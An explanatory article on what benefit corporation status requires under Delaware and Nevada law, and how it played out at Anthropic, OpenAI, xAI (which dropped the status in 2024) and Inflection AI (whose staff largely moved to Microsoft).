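# Benefit corporation status at Anthropic, xAI and Inflection AI

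## What does benefit corporation status require of an AI company?

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter, the founding document it files with a state, commits it to a public benefit as well as to its shareholders. It can sell shares and pay dividends like any other company, but its directors have to weigh a wider set of interests. Delaware, where most listed American companies are incorporated, calls its version a public benefit corporation, or PBC, while Nevada uses the term benefit corporation.

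xAI, Elon Musk's company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, became a benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped the status in 2024. Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, kept it while most of its staff moved to Microsoft. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, still had the status when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Whether the first two cases should change anyone's view of Anthropic depends partly on what the status obliges a company to do, which is set out in two fairly short statutes.

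### Ordinary corporations, nonprofits and B Corps

An ordinary Delaware corporation exists to create long-term value for its shareholders. Its directors may look after employees, customers or the public, but only as far as this also serves the shareholders' long-term wealth. The law firm Potter Anderson's client note *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) illustrates the rule with a 2010 case about the classified-ads site Craigslist. The court held that Craigslist's directors, having chosen a for-profit form, had to promote the company's value for the benefit of its shareholders.

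An AI company organized as an ordinary corporation can spend heavily on safety if its board connects the spending to the company's long-term value. That is usually easy, since a disaster would be bad for business. Benefit corporation law exists for decisions that are harder to justify this way because they protect the public but leave shareholders permanently poorer.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody has a claim on its profits. Under Delaware law, the state attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The PBC statute gives the attorney general no such role, and only shareholders can enforce a PBC's public commitment.

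"B Corp" is a private certification, which aspadari's *Bcorps B Boomin* compares to a Fair Trade label for a whole company. It is separate from benefit corporation status, which is a legal form, and a company can have either without the other.

### The Delaware rules

Delaware's rules for PBCs are in *Public Benefit Corporations*, sections 361 to 368 of Title 8 of the Delaware Code. Ordinary corporate law applies to a PBC except where these sections change it.

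The charter must state in its heading that the company is a PBC and name at least one specific public benefit. Section 362 defines a public benefit broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders in their role as shareholders. Artistic, medical, religious and technological effects all qualify. A company therefore largely writes its own commitment, which is valid even if it is vague.

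Section 365 contains the balancing duty. The board must manage the company in a way that balances

- the financial interests of shareholders,
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and
- the specific public benefit in the charter.

The section assigns no weights or order of priority, so a board can comply whether it gives safety a great deal of weight or, on most readings, fairly little.

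The same section also protects directors who get the balance wrong. They owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. A balancing decision satisfies their duties to shareholders and the company if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", which is a very easy standard to meet. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict.

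Delaware also lets companies shield directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), if a director without a conflict of interest fails to balance the required interests, that failure counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. Before 2020, Potter Anderson notes, a company had to write this protection into its charter, but it now applies by default.

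Section 366 requires a benefit report to shareholders at least every two years. The report must set out the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board in effect assesses the company against its own standards. The section doesn't require the company to publish the report or use an outside standard, although the company's charter or bylaws can require either. Descriptions of benefit corporations often get this wrong. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*, for instance, describes an annual report to shareholders and the public, which is more than Delaware requires. Anthropic does publish a report, its *Public Benefit Report* (2026).

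Section 367 limits who can sue to enforce the balancing duty. The plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For any listed company worth more than $100 million, $2 million is the lower threshold.

Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a law review study of AI start-ups. At that valuation, the 2 percent stake needed to bring an enforcement suit against an unlisted company is worth about $1.2 billion, which only a major investor could hold. Once a company lists, $2 million in shares is enough, and any mid-sized fund can buy that. Listing therefore lets many more shareholders sue, though section 365 still sets a low bar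 for directors to meet. People whom the company harms cannot bring an enforcement suit unless they own enough shares.

Leaving the status used to be hard in Delaware. According to Potter Anderson, the original 2013 statute required approval from 90% of the outstanding shares of each class, voting or not, to adopt or drop the status. The legislature relaxed this in 2015, and by 2020 the requirement was two-thirds of the outstanding voting shares. Delaware abolished the special vote on July 16, 2020. This made it unusual, because almost every state with a benefit corporation law had a two-thirds rule for such changes, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020).

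The default rule for any charter amendment now applies. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board must pass a resolution, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must approve it. A class of shares gets its own vote only if the amendment would harm that class's particular rights. A revised version of section 242 took effect on August 1, 2026, and kept this rule.

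The lower threshold made it easier for ordinary companies to become PBCs, as intended. It also lets a founder with most of the votes and a friendly board end the commitment at any time. A company that wants stronger protection has to put a higher vote requirement in its charter. Under Section 242, shareholders can remove that requirement only by the same higher vote.

### The Nevada rules

Nevada's benefit corporation law, chapter 78B of the Nevada Revised Statutes, requires more of companies than Delaware's on nearly every point except directors' exposure to damages.

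Every Nevada benefit corporation has the purpose of creating "general public benefit". State law defines this as a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole, measured against a third-party standard. A company may also name a specific benefit, but this is optional, and the purpose xAI filed was only the statutory phrase.

Directors must consider the effects of their decisions on shareholders, workers, customers, the community, the local and global environment, the company's short- and long-term interests, and its ability to achieve its public purpose. They need not rank any of these above another unless the company's charter declares that it will give priority to a specific benefit. An AI developer could use such a declaration to put safety first in a legally meaningful way.

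The company must deliver an annual benefit report to each shareholder within 120 days of the end of the financial year, or together with any other annual report. It must also post the report on its website, but may leave out directors' pay and financial or proprietary information from the posted version. The report must describe what the company did for the public, how far it succeeded and what got in the way. The board must also state whether, in its opinion, the company materially failed to pursue its purpose, and if so, how.

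The report must include an assessment of the company against a third-party standard. Under Nevada's chapter 78B, the standard's developer may have no material financial relationship with the company, may draw no more than a third of its governing body from the businesses it measures or their associations, and must publish its criteria and their weights. But the company applies the standard to itself, and the law doesn't require an audit or outside certification. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* mistakenly reported that an outsider has to assess a Nevada company's compliance.

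Nevada allows more kinds of plaintiffs: the company itself, any director, a shareholder who held at least 2% of a class or series when the disputed act took place, a holder of 5% of a parent company, and anyone the charter or bylaws authorize. A company could therefore give an outside body, such as a charity, the right to sue. Plaintiffs can sue over a missing report alone. Neither the company nor its directors owe damages for failing to create public benefit, but a successful plaintiff could get a court order and perhaps legal costs.

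A company can leave benefit corporation status only if at least two-thirds of the votes in every class and series approve, and holders of non-voting shares also get a vote. The chapter calls this a minimum status vote. The same vote is required for a merger that would end the status, and for a sale of substantially all the company's property outside the usual course of business. Delaware's PBC sections have no such rule for asset sales. Neither state's benefit corporation law requires a company to tell the public that it has left; filing an amended charter with the state is enough.

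| | Delaware (PBC) | Nevada (benefit corporation) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | At least one specific benefit, named in the charter | General public benefit; specific benefits optional |
| Directors' duty | Balance shareholders, affected people and the named benefit | Consider a list of interests; no ranking unless the company has declared one |
| Benefit report | At least every two years, to shareholders | Every year, to shareholders and on the website |
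| Third-party standard | Only if the charter or bylaws require it | Required, but no audit |
| Who may bring an enforcement suit | Holders of 2% of shares; in a listed company, 2% or $2 million in shares, whichever is less | The company, a director, a holder of 2% of a class or series, a 5% owner of a parent, others the charter or bylaws name |
| Vote to leave | Majority of outstanding voting shares, unless the charter sets a higher bar | Two-thirds of every class and series, including non-voting shares |

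### Which AI developers have adopted it

The form is less common among AI companies than the publicity suggests. When The Information's *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure* went through 96 American generative AI start-ups, only four were nonprofits or benefit corporations. The adopters do, however, include some of the most prominent developers:

- Anthropic, founded in 2021, is a Delaware PBC.
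- Inflection AI, founded in 2022, was also a PBC.
- xAI became a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up the status in May 2024, as the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) records.
- Thinking Machines Lab, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati co-founded in February 2025, is a PBC according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*; eWeek also reported the structure. Thinking Machines Lab's own homepage does not mention it.
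- OpenAI Group, the business arm of OpenAI, became a Delaware PBC on October 28, 2025.

Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are all ordinary for-profit businesses in the Future of Life Institute's survey.

A few listed PBCs existed before Anthropic. The insurer Lemonade went public as one in 2020. Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, was already listed when it converted in early 2021, a few months after Delaware lowered the shareholder vote required to convert. The eyewear retailer Warby Parker, the example in *What Is a Public Benefit Corporation?* (Whitfield, 2026), listed later that year. None of them has a purpose that could plausibly require it to hold back its main product, so they offer little guidance on what an AI company would do in that position.

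### OpenAI's conversion

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, with a cap on investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a PBC and releasing it from the nonprofit's control. According to Cyprus Mail's *Why OpenAI plans transition to public benefit corporation* (2025), it wanted to raise capital for an expensive race against companies such as Google. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control.

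OpenAI carried out the rest of its restructuring plan in October. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the PBC and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises far enough. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also records that the nonprofit keeps control.

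Jennings set conditions before agreeing not to object. The PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release, and the committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board. The Delaware Department of Justice also secured advance notice of significant governance changes.

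These conditions go well beyond section 365, which would have required the directors to balance safety against profit. They exist because OpenAI started as a charity and an attorney general had legal authority over it. A company founded as a PBC never has to negotiate conditions of this kind. Section 367 would also have given outsiders little power over OpenAI. The Foundation's stake implies a total value of about $500 billion, so while the company remains private, shareholders would need about $10 billion in shares to bring an enforcement suit.

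Overlapping boards also weaken the nonprofit's control. At the conversion, seven of the Foundation's eight directors sat on the PBC's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The conditions require one of the seven to leave the PBC's board within a year.

### Why AI companies want the status

Companies that become benefit corporations usually say the status gives them legal room to act against their owners' financial interests if they have to delay a model or refuse a profitable use of it. According to Fan and Nguyen, Anthropic argues that AI may bring unusually large harms and benefits to people outside the market, from national security risks to gains in health, and that law and social norms have not caught up. On this view, most daily decisions involve no conflict with commercial success, and the structure is meant for extreme events.

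Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can say openly that they chose public safety over profit, while directors of an ordinary corporation would have to present the choice as good for shareholders. But PBC status does not require directors to put safety first, and the clause that protects them when they do protects them equally when they put revenue first.

Critics argue that benefit corporation status improves a company's reputation while requiring little of it. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls the practice "ethics-washing" and argues that it helps companies avoid closer oversight. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups* is also critical. The Basis Point article's main example is xAI, which it describes as a public benefit corporation, and it cites the episode in which Grok praised Hitler. But that happened in July 2025,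 more than a year after xAI had given up the status. The error somewhat supports the critics' case, since xAI was still being described as a benefit corporation when it no longer had the obligations of one.

Andrew Harper, a corporate lawyer quoted by The Information, said that structures such as the benefit corporation "create friction for investors", which may decide whether an unknown start-up gets funded. Well-known AI companies have still raised large sums. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion within five months of its founding, and SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI two months after OpenAI became a benefit corporation. A founder may sincerely want the legal room to weigh other goals against profit and also enjoy the reputation that the status brings, and the charter will look the same whatever the motive.

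Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, doubts that the choice of corporate form matters much. She compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have three different structures, and concludes that all of them resolve tensions in favor of financial interest because building AI takes so much capital. This strong claim is hard to test from outside, because a board that gives up some revenue for safety may never announce it. Her point about capital is harder to dismiss, since investors can influence a company by declining to fund it, and a balancing duty does not replace their money.

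*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, makes the related criticism that benefit corporation law protects directors from shareholders' lawsuits, campaigns and votes, while the greater threat to a private AI company's mission may come from elsewhere in the technology industry. OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 fits this criticism well. Its nonprofit board, which had no shareholders of its own to answer to, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Neither Delaware's benefit corporation statute nor Nevada's would have helped the board against a walkout.

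## Why did xAI take benefit corporation status and then drop it?

xAI gave no public reason for becoming a benefit corporation or for ceasing to be one. The dates are easier to establish than the motives, although many accounts get those wrong too.

### When xAI held the status

Nevada's records suggest that xAI became a benefit corporation slightly after it was founded. The usual account, repeated in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, is that Musk founded it as one. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's business portal, shows the filings for X.AI Corp., xAI's legal name, as of the evening of April 14, 2023. It lists for-profit articles of incorporation and an initial list, both dated March 9, and no amendment.

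A Nevada benefit corporation is also a for-profit company and can declare its status in its original articles, so the words "for-profit" don't settle the question. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that uses the courts and public advocacy to make new technology safer, settled it by searching xAI's filings. The Future of Life Institute, citing LASST, reports that xAI began as an ordinary company in March 2023, became a benefit corporation by amendment in April, and ended the status with another amendment in May 2024. The printout shows no amendment by April 14, so the first one must have reached the state's records in the second half of that month.

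April 2023 is the better-supported start date for xAI's benefit corporation status, which would mean the status lasted about thirteen months. When The Information broke the news of the status in December 2023, it cited a document filed with Nevada in late November. If the status began with that filing, it lasted only about six months. But the filing is compatible with an April start, because a company can file amended articles that repeat a status it already has. One guess is that xAI amended its articles to create shares for new investors, as companies often do. It was planning to raise at least $1 billion around that time, according to The Decoder.

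### Why xAI may have wanted it

xAI's stated purpose does little to explain its choices. The company promised to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment", which is Nevada's standard wording. It could have added a specific benefit, such as promoting "the arts, sciences or advancement of knowledge", an example listed in Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2026) that would have suited xAI's stated aim of understanding the universe. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure Mandate* (2025) recorded scientific discovery as xAI's registered purpose, but the institute's later account, which draws on LASST's search, gives only the standard wording.

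Becoming a benefit corporation was probably easy for xAI in April 2023. Nevada requires a two-thirds vote of every class of shares, and shareholders who object can make the company buy their shares at market value. A company a few weeks old usually has few shareholders, so neither rule is much of an obstacle.

Musk also knew about this kind of structure already. At his 2026 trial against OpenAI, he acknowledged that in 2017, during talks about OpenAI's future, he had told a representative to file paperwork for a for-profit "B-Corp", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026). OpenAI ended up not needing it. By "B-Corp" he presumably meant a benefit corporation, not the B Corp certification.

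*From Algorithms to Altruism*, a note by the law firm Farrell Fritz, lists the usual attractions of benefit corporation status for an AI start-up: trust from customers and regulators, an advantage in recruiting, and access to investors who care about social impact. Critics see the status mainly as a way to gain trust. Gizmodo wrote in 2023 that AI companies were betting on trust and "gearing up to position themselves as the good guys".

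Publicity seems an unlikely motive, since xAI said little about the status, which became public about eight months later when a reporter found a state filing. Others did publicize it. ImpactAlpha's *Musk plays savior, Andreessen goes Marxist* cited the status in discussing Musk's wish for AI to benefit humanity, though it mistakenly placed the company in Delaware.

### Did xAI skip a benefit report?

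After xAI's exit from benefit corporation status became public, MediaPost, citing CNBC, wrote that the company had failed to deliver the annual reports Nevada requires. This criticism is fair only if a report was due before the status ended.

Nevada's statute, as published on FindLaw, sets the deadline at 120 days after the end of the company's fiscal year. If xAI used the calendar year, its 2023 report was due on April 29, 2024. xAI dropped its status in May, between two days and about a month later, so it was still a benefit corporation when it missed the deadline. This holds whether the status began in April or November 2023, because xAI had it at the end of the year in either case.

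A breach of the reporting requirement seems likely, but the dates alone don't prove one. If xAI's fiscal year ended in February or later, the deadline fell after xAI gave up benefit corporation status. The statute also lets a company send the benefit report with any other annual report to its shareholders, which might come later. Shareholders may also have received a report in private, though the law requires a version on the company's website as well.

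Outsiders had little chance of noticing. In *How Is It That xAI's (Naïve) Grok Does Not Reveal that xAI…*, the blogger Lambert Strether (2025) reported that he could not get xAI's articles of incorporation from Nevada's portal, which also has no way to search for benefit corporations as a category. He quoted the 120-day rule and concluded in January 2025 that it was probably too soon to expect a report. By then the likely deadline had passed more than eight months earlier, and xAI was no longer a benefit corporation.

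### What Musk and his lawyers told the courts

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, then later dropped that case and sued again in federal court. He mainly accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. xAI gave up its own public purpose about three months after the first lawsuit.

In November 2024 xAI joined the federal case as a plaintiff. The *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), filed by Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff, calls xAI "a public benefit corporation" and says xAI is suing so that AI develops safely "for all stakeholders and society at large". xAI had dropped benefit corporation status six months earlier. Musk declared under penalty of perjury that the facts in the complaint were true to the best of his knowledge, which he based partly on his position as xAI's chief executive.

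Toberoff repeated the claim on May 22, 2025, in the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025). MediaPost reported this version, but it is weaker evidence than the November one. According to a footnote, the plaintiffs were under a court order and left nearly all of the earlier text unchanged apart from a few claims. The November version is more damaging because Musk personally vouched for it.

The lawyers may have made an honest mistake, perhaps by copying an old description of the company. OpenAI (2025) also called xAI a public benefit corporation in its counterclaims that April, even though it had good reason to look for errors. Musk is harder to excuse because a chief executive would normally know that his company had put such a change to its shareholders, although he may not have noticed one phrase in a 107-page document. xAI's competition claims didn't depend on its legal form, so the error mostly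 made xAI look more public-spirited than it was.

LASST published its findings on August 25, 2025. Three days later, xAI's *Complaint* (2025) in an unrelated trade secrets case described X.AI Corp. simply as "a Nevada corporation". This differs from the earlier wording, but it isn't an admission, because the description would also be accurate for a benefit corporation.

At the trial in April 2026, Musk's own attorney asked him why he had created xAI as a for-profit. Musk answered that a founder can choose either form but can't "create something as a nonprofit and turn it into a for profit", which he compared to having your cake and eating it too.

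This distinction is reasonable as far as it goes. Donors gave OpenAI money for a charitable purpose, whereas xAI's investors bought shares in a business and had a vote on whether it kept its status. But even if Musk is right about charity law, he could still be accused of hypocrisy, because his complaint also attacked OpenAI for failing to put "safety and transparency above profit", and xAI had dropped a much weaker public commitment of its own without telling anyone outside the company.

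OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued in her closing statement that if Musk really thought advanced AI had to come from a nonprofit, he would have set up xAI as one, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims.

### Possible reasons for leaving

The most obvious possible reason is that xAI was raising money. According to a press report that Fan and Nguyen cite, news of a $6 billion investment round came out on May 27, 2024, the same month xAI dropped the status. Farrell Fritz describes several features of benefit corporations that investors may dislike: directors can put the public benefit ahead of returns, shareholders can sue over how the board balances the two, and buyers may find the company less attractive. xAI may have wanted to remove these concerns before new money came in.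 Dropping the status before the investment would also have been simpler, because Nevada's rules would have given any new class of shares its own vote on the exit. But the Future of Life Institute gives only the month of the exit, so it is unclear whether the exit or the investment round came first.

There is good reason to doubt that investors insisted on xAI dropping the status. Anthropic had already attracted more than $6 billion from Google and Amazon as a public benefit corporation, by Gizmodo's count. While xAI held the status, it too was planning to raise at least $1 billion. In late 2024 the law firm Farrell Fritz wondered whether investors in a further $5 billion round had overlooked the risks of benefit corporation status, not realizing that xAI had already dropped it.

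A wish to avoid paperwork would explain the timing at least as well. Nevada requires a benefit corporation to produce a yearly benefit report and to print its status on every share certificate. xAI dropped the status within about a month of the likely deadline for its first report. If xAI had never taken these duties very seriously, it might well have decided to drop the status rather than start complying when the first report came due. There is no direct evidence for this explanation.

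It's also possible that the status had made almost no difference to how xAI was run, since it places only light duties on directors. That would explain why shareholders agreed to give it up, but not why anyone asked them to, unless the status was getting in the way of something.

If xAI held the shareholder vote that the law required, every class of its shareholders approved dropping benefit corporation status, so its main investors knew about the change and it was secret only from the public.

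LASST draws the broad conclusion that organizing AI companies as public benefit corporations "is not a robust way to ensure safe AI systems". The case supports the point that the status may not last, since xAI dropped it after about a year even though Nevada's default rule for leaving is stricter than Delaware's. It is weaker evidence on whether the status affects a company's behavior while it lasts, since nobody has identified a decision that xAI made differently because of it.

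Critics suspect that the label served mainly as publicity, which is plausible but hard to prove. Even if reputation were its only benefit, xAI would have had reason to keep the label, since it required so little. But xAI turned out not to need it, because the company still got credit for the status for another fifteen months after dropping it. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 safety index, for example, listed xAI as a benefit corporation. The same entry said that Nevada's attorney general could sue a company that drifts from its mission, but Nevada's law does not list the attorney general among the plaintiffs it names.

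### Memphis and the mergers

About a month after dropping benefit corporation status, xAI began running dozens of natural gas turbines to power its data center in Memphis, Tennessee. MediaPost reported in 2025 that the pollution controls promised by xAI and its supplier were not yet in place, and that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, was suing xAI under the Clean Air Act. MediaPost presented the turbines as a change in xAI's environmental approach now that the company no longer had the status.

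The order of events doesn't show that one caused the other. A project of this size takes planning, so xAI may well have decided on the turbines while it was still a benefit corporation. The status would not have prohibited them. Nevada's law would have required the directors to consider the local community and the environment, and to report on the company's environmental performance for 2024. Memphis residents could not have sued under that law. The status might have led to an unflattering benefit report, and possibly some pressure from shareholders, but it probably would not have stopped the project.

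xAI has since become part of a larger group. By August 2025 it owned X, the social network formerly called Twitter. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then acquired xAI while preparing for its own stock market listing, as Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported during the trial. Because xAI had already left the status, neither deal needed the special vote that Nevada requires when a merger would end it. There is no sign that xAI has taken the status up again, and a law school lecture by Gadinis (2026) that July listed it as a standard corporation. Nor is there any indication that SpaceX has adopted it.

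## What did the status do for Inflection AI when Microsoft hired its staff?

Inflection AI is still a benefit corporation, a status that xAI gave up. The status didn't prevent most of Inflection AI's staff from leaving for Microsoft in March 2024, or Microsoft from licensing its technology, and nothing on the public record shows that it affected the terms.

### Inflection's public purpose

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with AI researcher Karén Simonyan and investor Reid Hoffman. Its main product, Pi, was a free chatbot designed as a supportive companion. In 2023 the company raised $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*.

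Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023) explained in *An Inflection point*, the post that introduced Pi, why they had made the company a PBC. They wrote that AI had reached a moment when "a responsible, safety-first approach matters more than ever". They said Inflection's purpose was to develop products that "harness the power of AI to improve human well-being and productivity", while respecting individual freedoms, working for the common good and widely benefiting current and future generations. They called the legal form "a modest step in the right direction".

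This purpose is so broad that almost any useful AI product would serve it. It doesn't mention safety, although that was the founders' reason for choosing benefit corporation status, and it doesn't limit who may use or control the technology.

The founders didn't name the state where they incorporated. Delaware is the most likely, because their description of the directors' duty is almost word for word the same as section 362 of the Delaware code, as Farrell Fritz quotes it, though this doesn't prove they incorporated there.

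### The March 2024 deal

The fullest account of the deal comes from Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). The regulator blacked out most of the figures before publishing it. The companies had a letter of intent by March 1, and they announced the deal on March 19. It had five parts:

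- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees, and most of the roughly 70 accepted. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.
- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property, which left Inflection free to keep using its technology and to license it to others.
- Inflection and its shareholders, also for a fee, gave up any legal claims against Microsoft over the hiring.
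- Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend it.
- Microsoft lent Inflection some of its own former engineers for a transition period, so that they could help the people who replaced them.

The prices come from press reports that cite unnamed sources. The Information first reported a total of about $650 million. The South China Morning Post reported that about $620 million of this was for the license and $30 million was for the waiver of legal claims.

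Inflection used the license fee to help repay its investors, who got their money back with a modest return. The $650 million was less than half of the more than $1.5 billion Inflection had raised, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024). The rest of the repayment presumably came from money the company had not yet spent. Microsoft was one of the investors, so it may have received some of its own payment back.

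Hoffman was a director of both companies, which gave him a conflict of interest unless he stayed out of the votes. *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection* (Robison, 2024) pointed out that he would have had to recuse himself from an outright acquisition. Hoffman wrote on LinkedIn that all of Inflection's investors would "have a good outcome today".

### Why it was not formally an acquisition

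Microsoft bought no shares in Inflection, which kept its products, brand and intellectual property. The employees resigned and signed new contracts individually, and no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted. In his message to staff, Microsoft's chief executive called the change an "organizational update" (Nadella, 2024, *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*).

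Microsoft told the CMA that it did not want to buy the whole company because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot, and didn't need Pi or its users. Robison suggested that Microsoft also had a regulatory reason to avoid a purchase, since regulators were already examining large technology companies' AI partnerships and would almost certainly have challenged it. Both explanations could be true.

The CMA decided in September 2024 that the deal counted as a merger. Microsoft had argued that it acquired only "bare assets", the kind of workers and license any company can get on the open market. The CMA replied that AI models quickly become obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing them, so the team is the core of the business. Microsoft had hired nearly all of that team, with its shared projects and ways of working, and the license let the team keep using what it had built.

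The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal, because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Pi had a very small share of British visits to chatbot sites and had struggled to keep its users. Rivals could easily copy Pi's features, and none of the potential business customers who had looked at Inflection's models found anything that made them more attractive than established alternatives.

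Other authorities reached no decision on the merits:

- The European Commission considered the deal a merger, but it was too small for automatic review. Seven member states had asked the Commission to examine it anyway. They withdrew after a court ruled that countries can't refer deals they have no power to review themselves, according to IEU Monitoring (2024).
- Germany's competition authority said that hiring a company's staff can count as a merger, but that Inflection did too little business in Germany for it to have jurisdiction. It explained this in the Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024).
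- The US Federal Trade Commission looked into whether the companies had structured the deal to avoid a merger review, according to Kiplinger's *Microsoft AI Startup Deal Investigated by FTC*. Microsoft said it was confident that it had complied with the law. The agency has not announced a result.

All of these authorities were concerned with competition, so the CMA's clearance doesn't show whether Inflection's directors respected the company's public purpose. But its reasoning matters for benefit corporations, because the CMA found that the former Inflection team carried on at least the consumer side of Inflection's work inside Microsoft. If that is right, the work moved to a company that had made no such public commitment, and Inflection still had the commitment but had lost most of the people able to carry it out.

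An ordinary takeover might not have protected Inflection's public benefit purpose any better, since a simple majority vote can end PBC status in Delaware. Even Nevada's special vote on asset sales would probably not have covered this deal, because Inflection still owned its technology afterwards.

### What the balancing duty could have changed

The balancing duty binds only a PBC's directors. Inflection's employees were free to take other jobs, and Microsoft had no obligation to pursue Inflection's purpose after licensing its models. Blaming PBC law for the departures would be unfair, because no corporate form can make employees stay.

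Inflection's board still had some choices. According to the CMA, Microsoft's job offers were conditional on the waiver of legal claims, so the directors could have asked for something besides money in return. They might have sought a promise that Microsoft would use the technology in line with Inflection's purpose, or a longer period of engineering help for Pi.

It is unclear how hard Inflection's board could have bargained. One person, apparently an investor, told the CMA that Inflection had considered other plans, such as selling to businesses. Suleyman wanted something else, which the CMA blacked out, and the company then decided the deal was the right choice. If he was determined to leave, a board that refused the deal might have lost him and much of the team anyway, along with the $650 million.

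The payout to investors is a clearer case for the balancing duty. Inflection could not spend that money on Pi or on new staff. The South China Morning Post reported that the company was also trying to offload computing capacity and get a partial refund from its cloud provider, CoreWeave. Five months later it limited free use of Pi to reduce the strain on its chips. A board that gave the public benefit more weight might have kept more of the money. But the duty also covers shareholders' financial interests, and a company with few employees might not have spent a large reserve well. Delaware's lenient standard would probably have protected either choice, at least for directors without a conflict of interest.

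The directors could also have concluded that the deal served the company's purpose. Inflection was struggling to keep up with larger rivals, and Microsoft could give the departing team far more resources to build AI for consumers. Hoffman made a similar argument about the remaining company in a post quoted by *Microsoft Taps Inflection AI Co-Founders to Run Microsoft AI* (2024), writing that it would "continue on its mission" and reach more people than ever.

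There is no public record that the board weighed the public benefit. Inflection AI's announcement, *The new Inflection* (2024), promised no immediate changes to Pi and no sharing of users' data without consent, but it didn't mention PBC status. The partly redacted reasons for the deal that the CMA published concern Pi's difficulties, the team's ambitions and the shift to business customers. The directors may still have discussed the public benefit in private, or covered it in a benefit report that only shareholders saw.

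A legal challenge was unlikely. Delaware requires a 2% stake to bring an enforcement suit. At Inflection's 2023 valuation, that stake was worth $80 million, and the investors who held that much had just got their money back. Pi's users, who had more reason to object, had no right to sue.

### Inflection after the deal

Inflection survived and kept its status. Its new chief executive, Sean White, hired a new leadership team and turned to business customers, while still describing Inflection as a "Public Benefit Company" two months after the deal (White, 2024, *Redefining the Future of AI*). He also kept Pi running, though Robison had called it "soon-to-be-extinct".

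In Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (March 2025), White said that keeping Pi going was partly "the execution of the public benefit corp". He said the legal form and a supportive board allowed choices that might look like giving the product away. This is the most specific claim anyone at Inflection has made about the status changing a decision, and it is plausible. But White also said that Pi showed off the company's conversational skill and taught it how people use AI at work, so an ordinary company might have kept Pi free as well.

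He added that the form gives people a way to ask why they should trust the company not to abandon them. But PBC law doesn't give users a right to an answer.

White said in the same interview that Inflection was independent and that there had been "no acquisition". The company had bought two small companies, BoostKPI and Jelled.ai, and was selling models that businesses, including one in wealth management, could run on their own systems. It was still building new models, but White did not intend to join the race to train on hundreds of thousands of chips. He considered the pursuit of artificial general intelligence a distraction.

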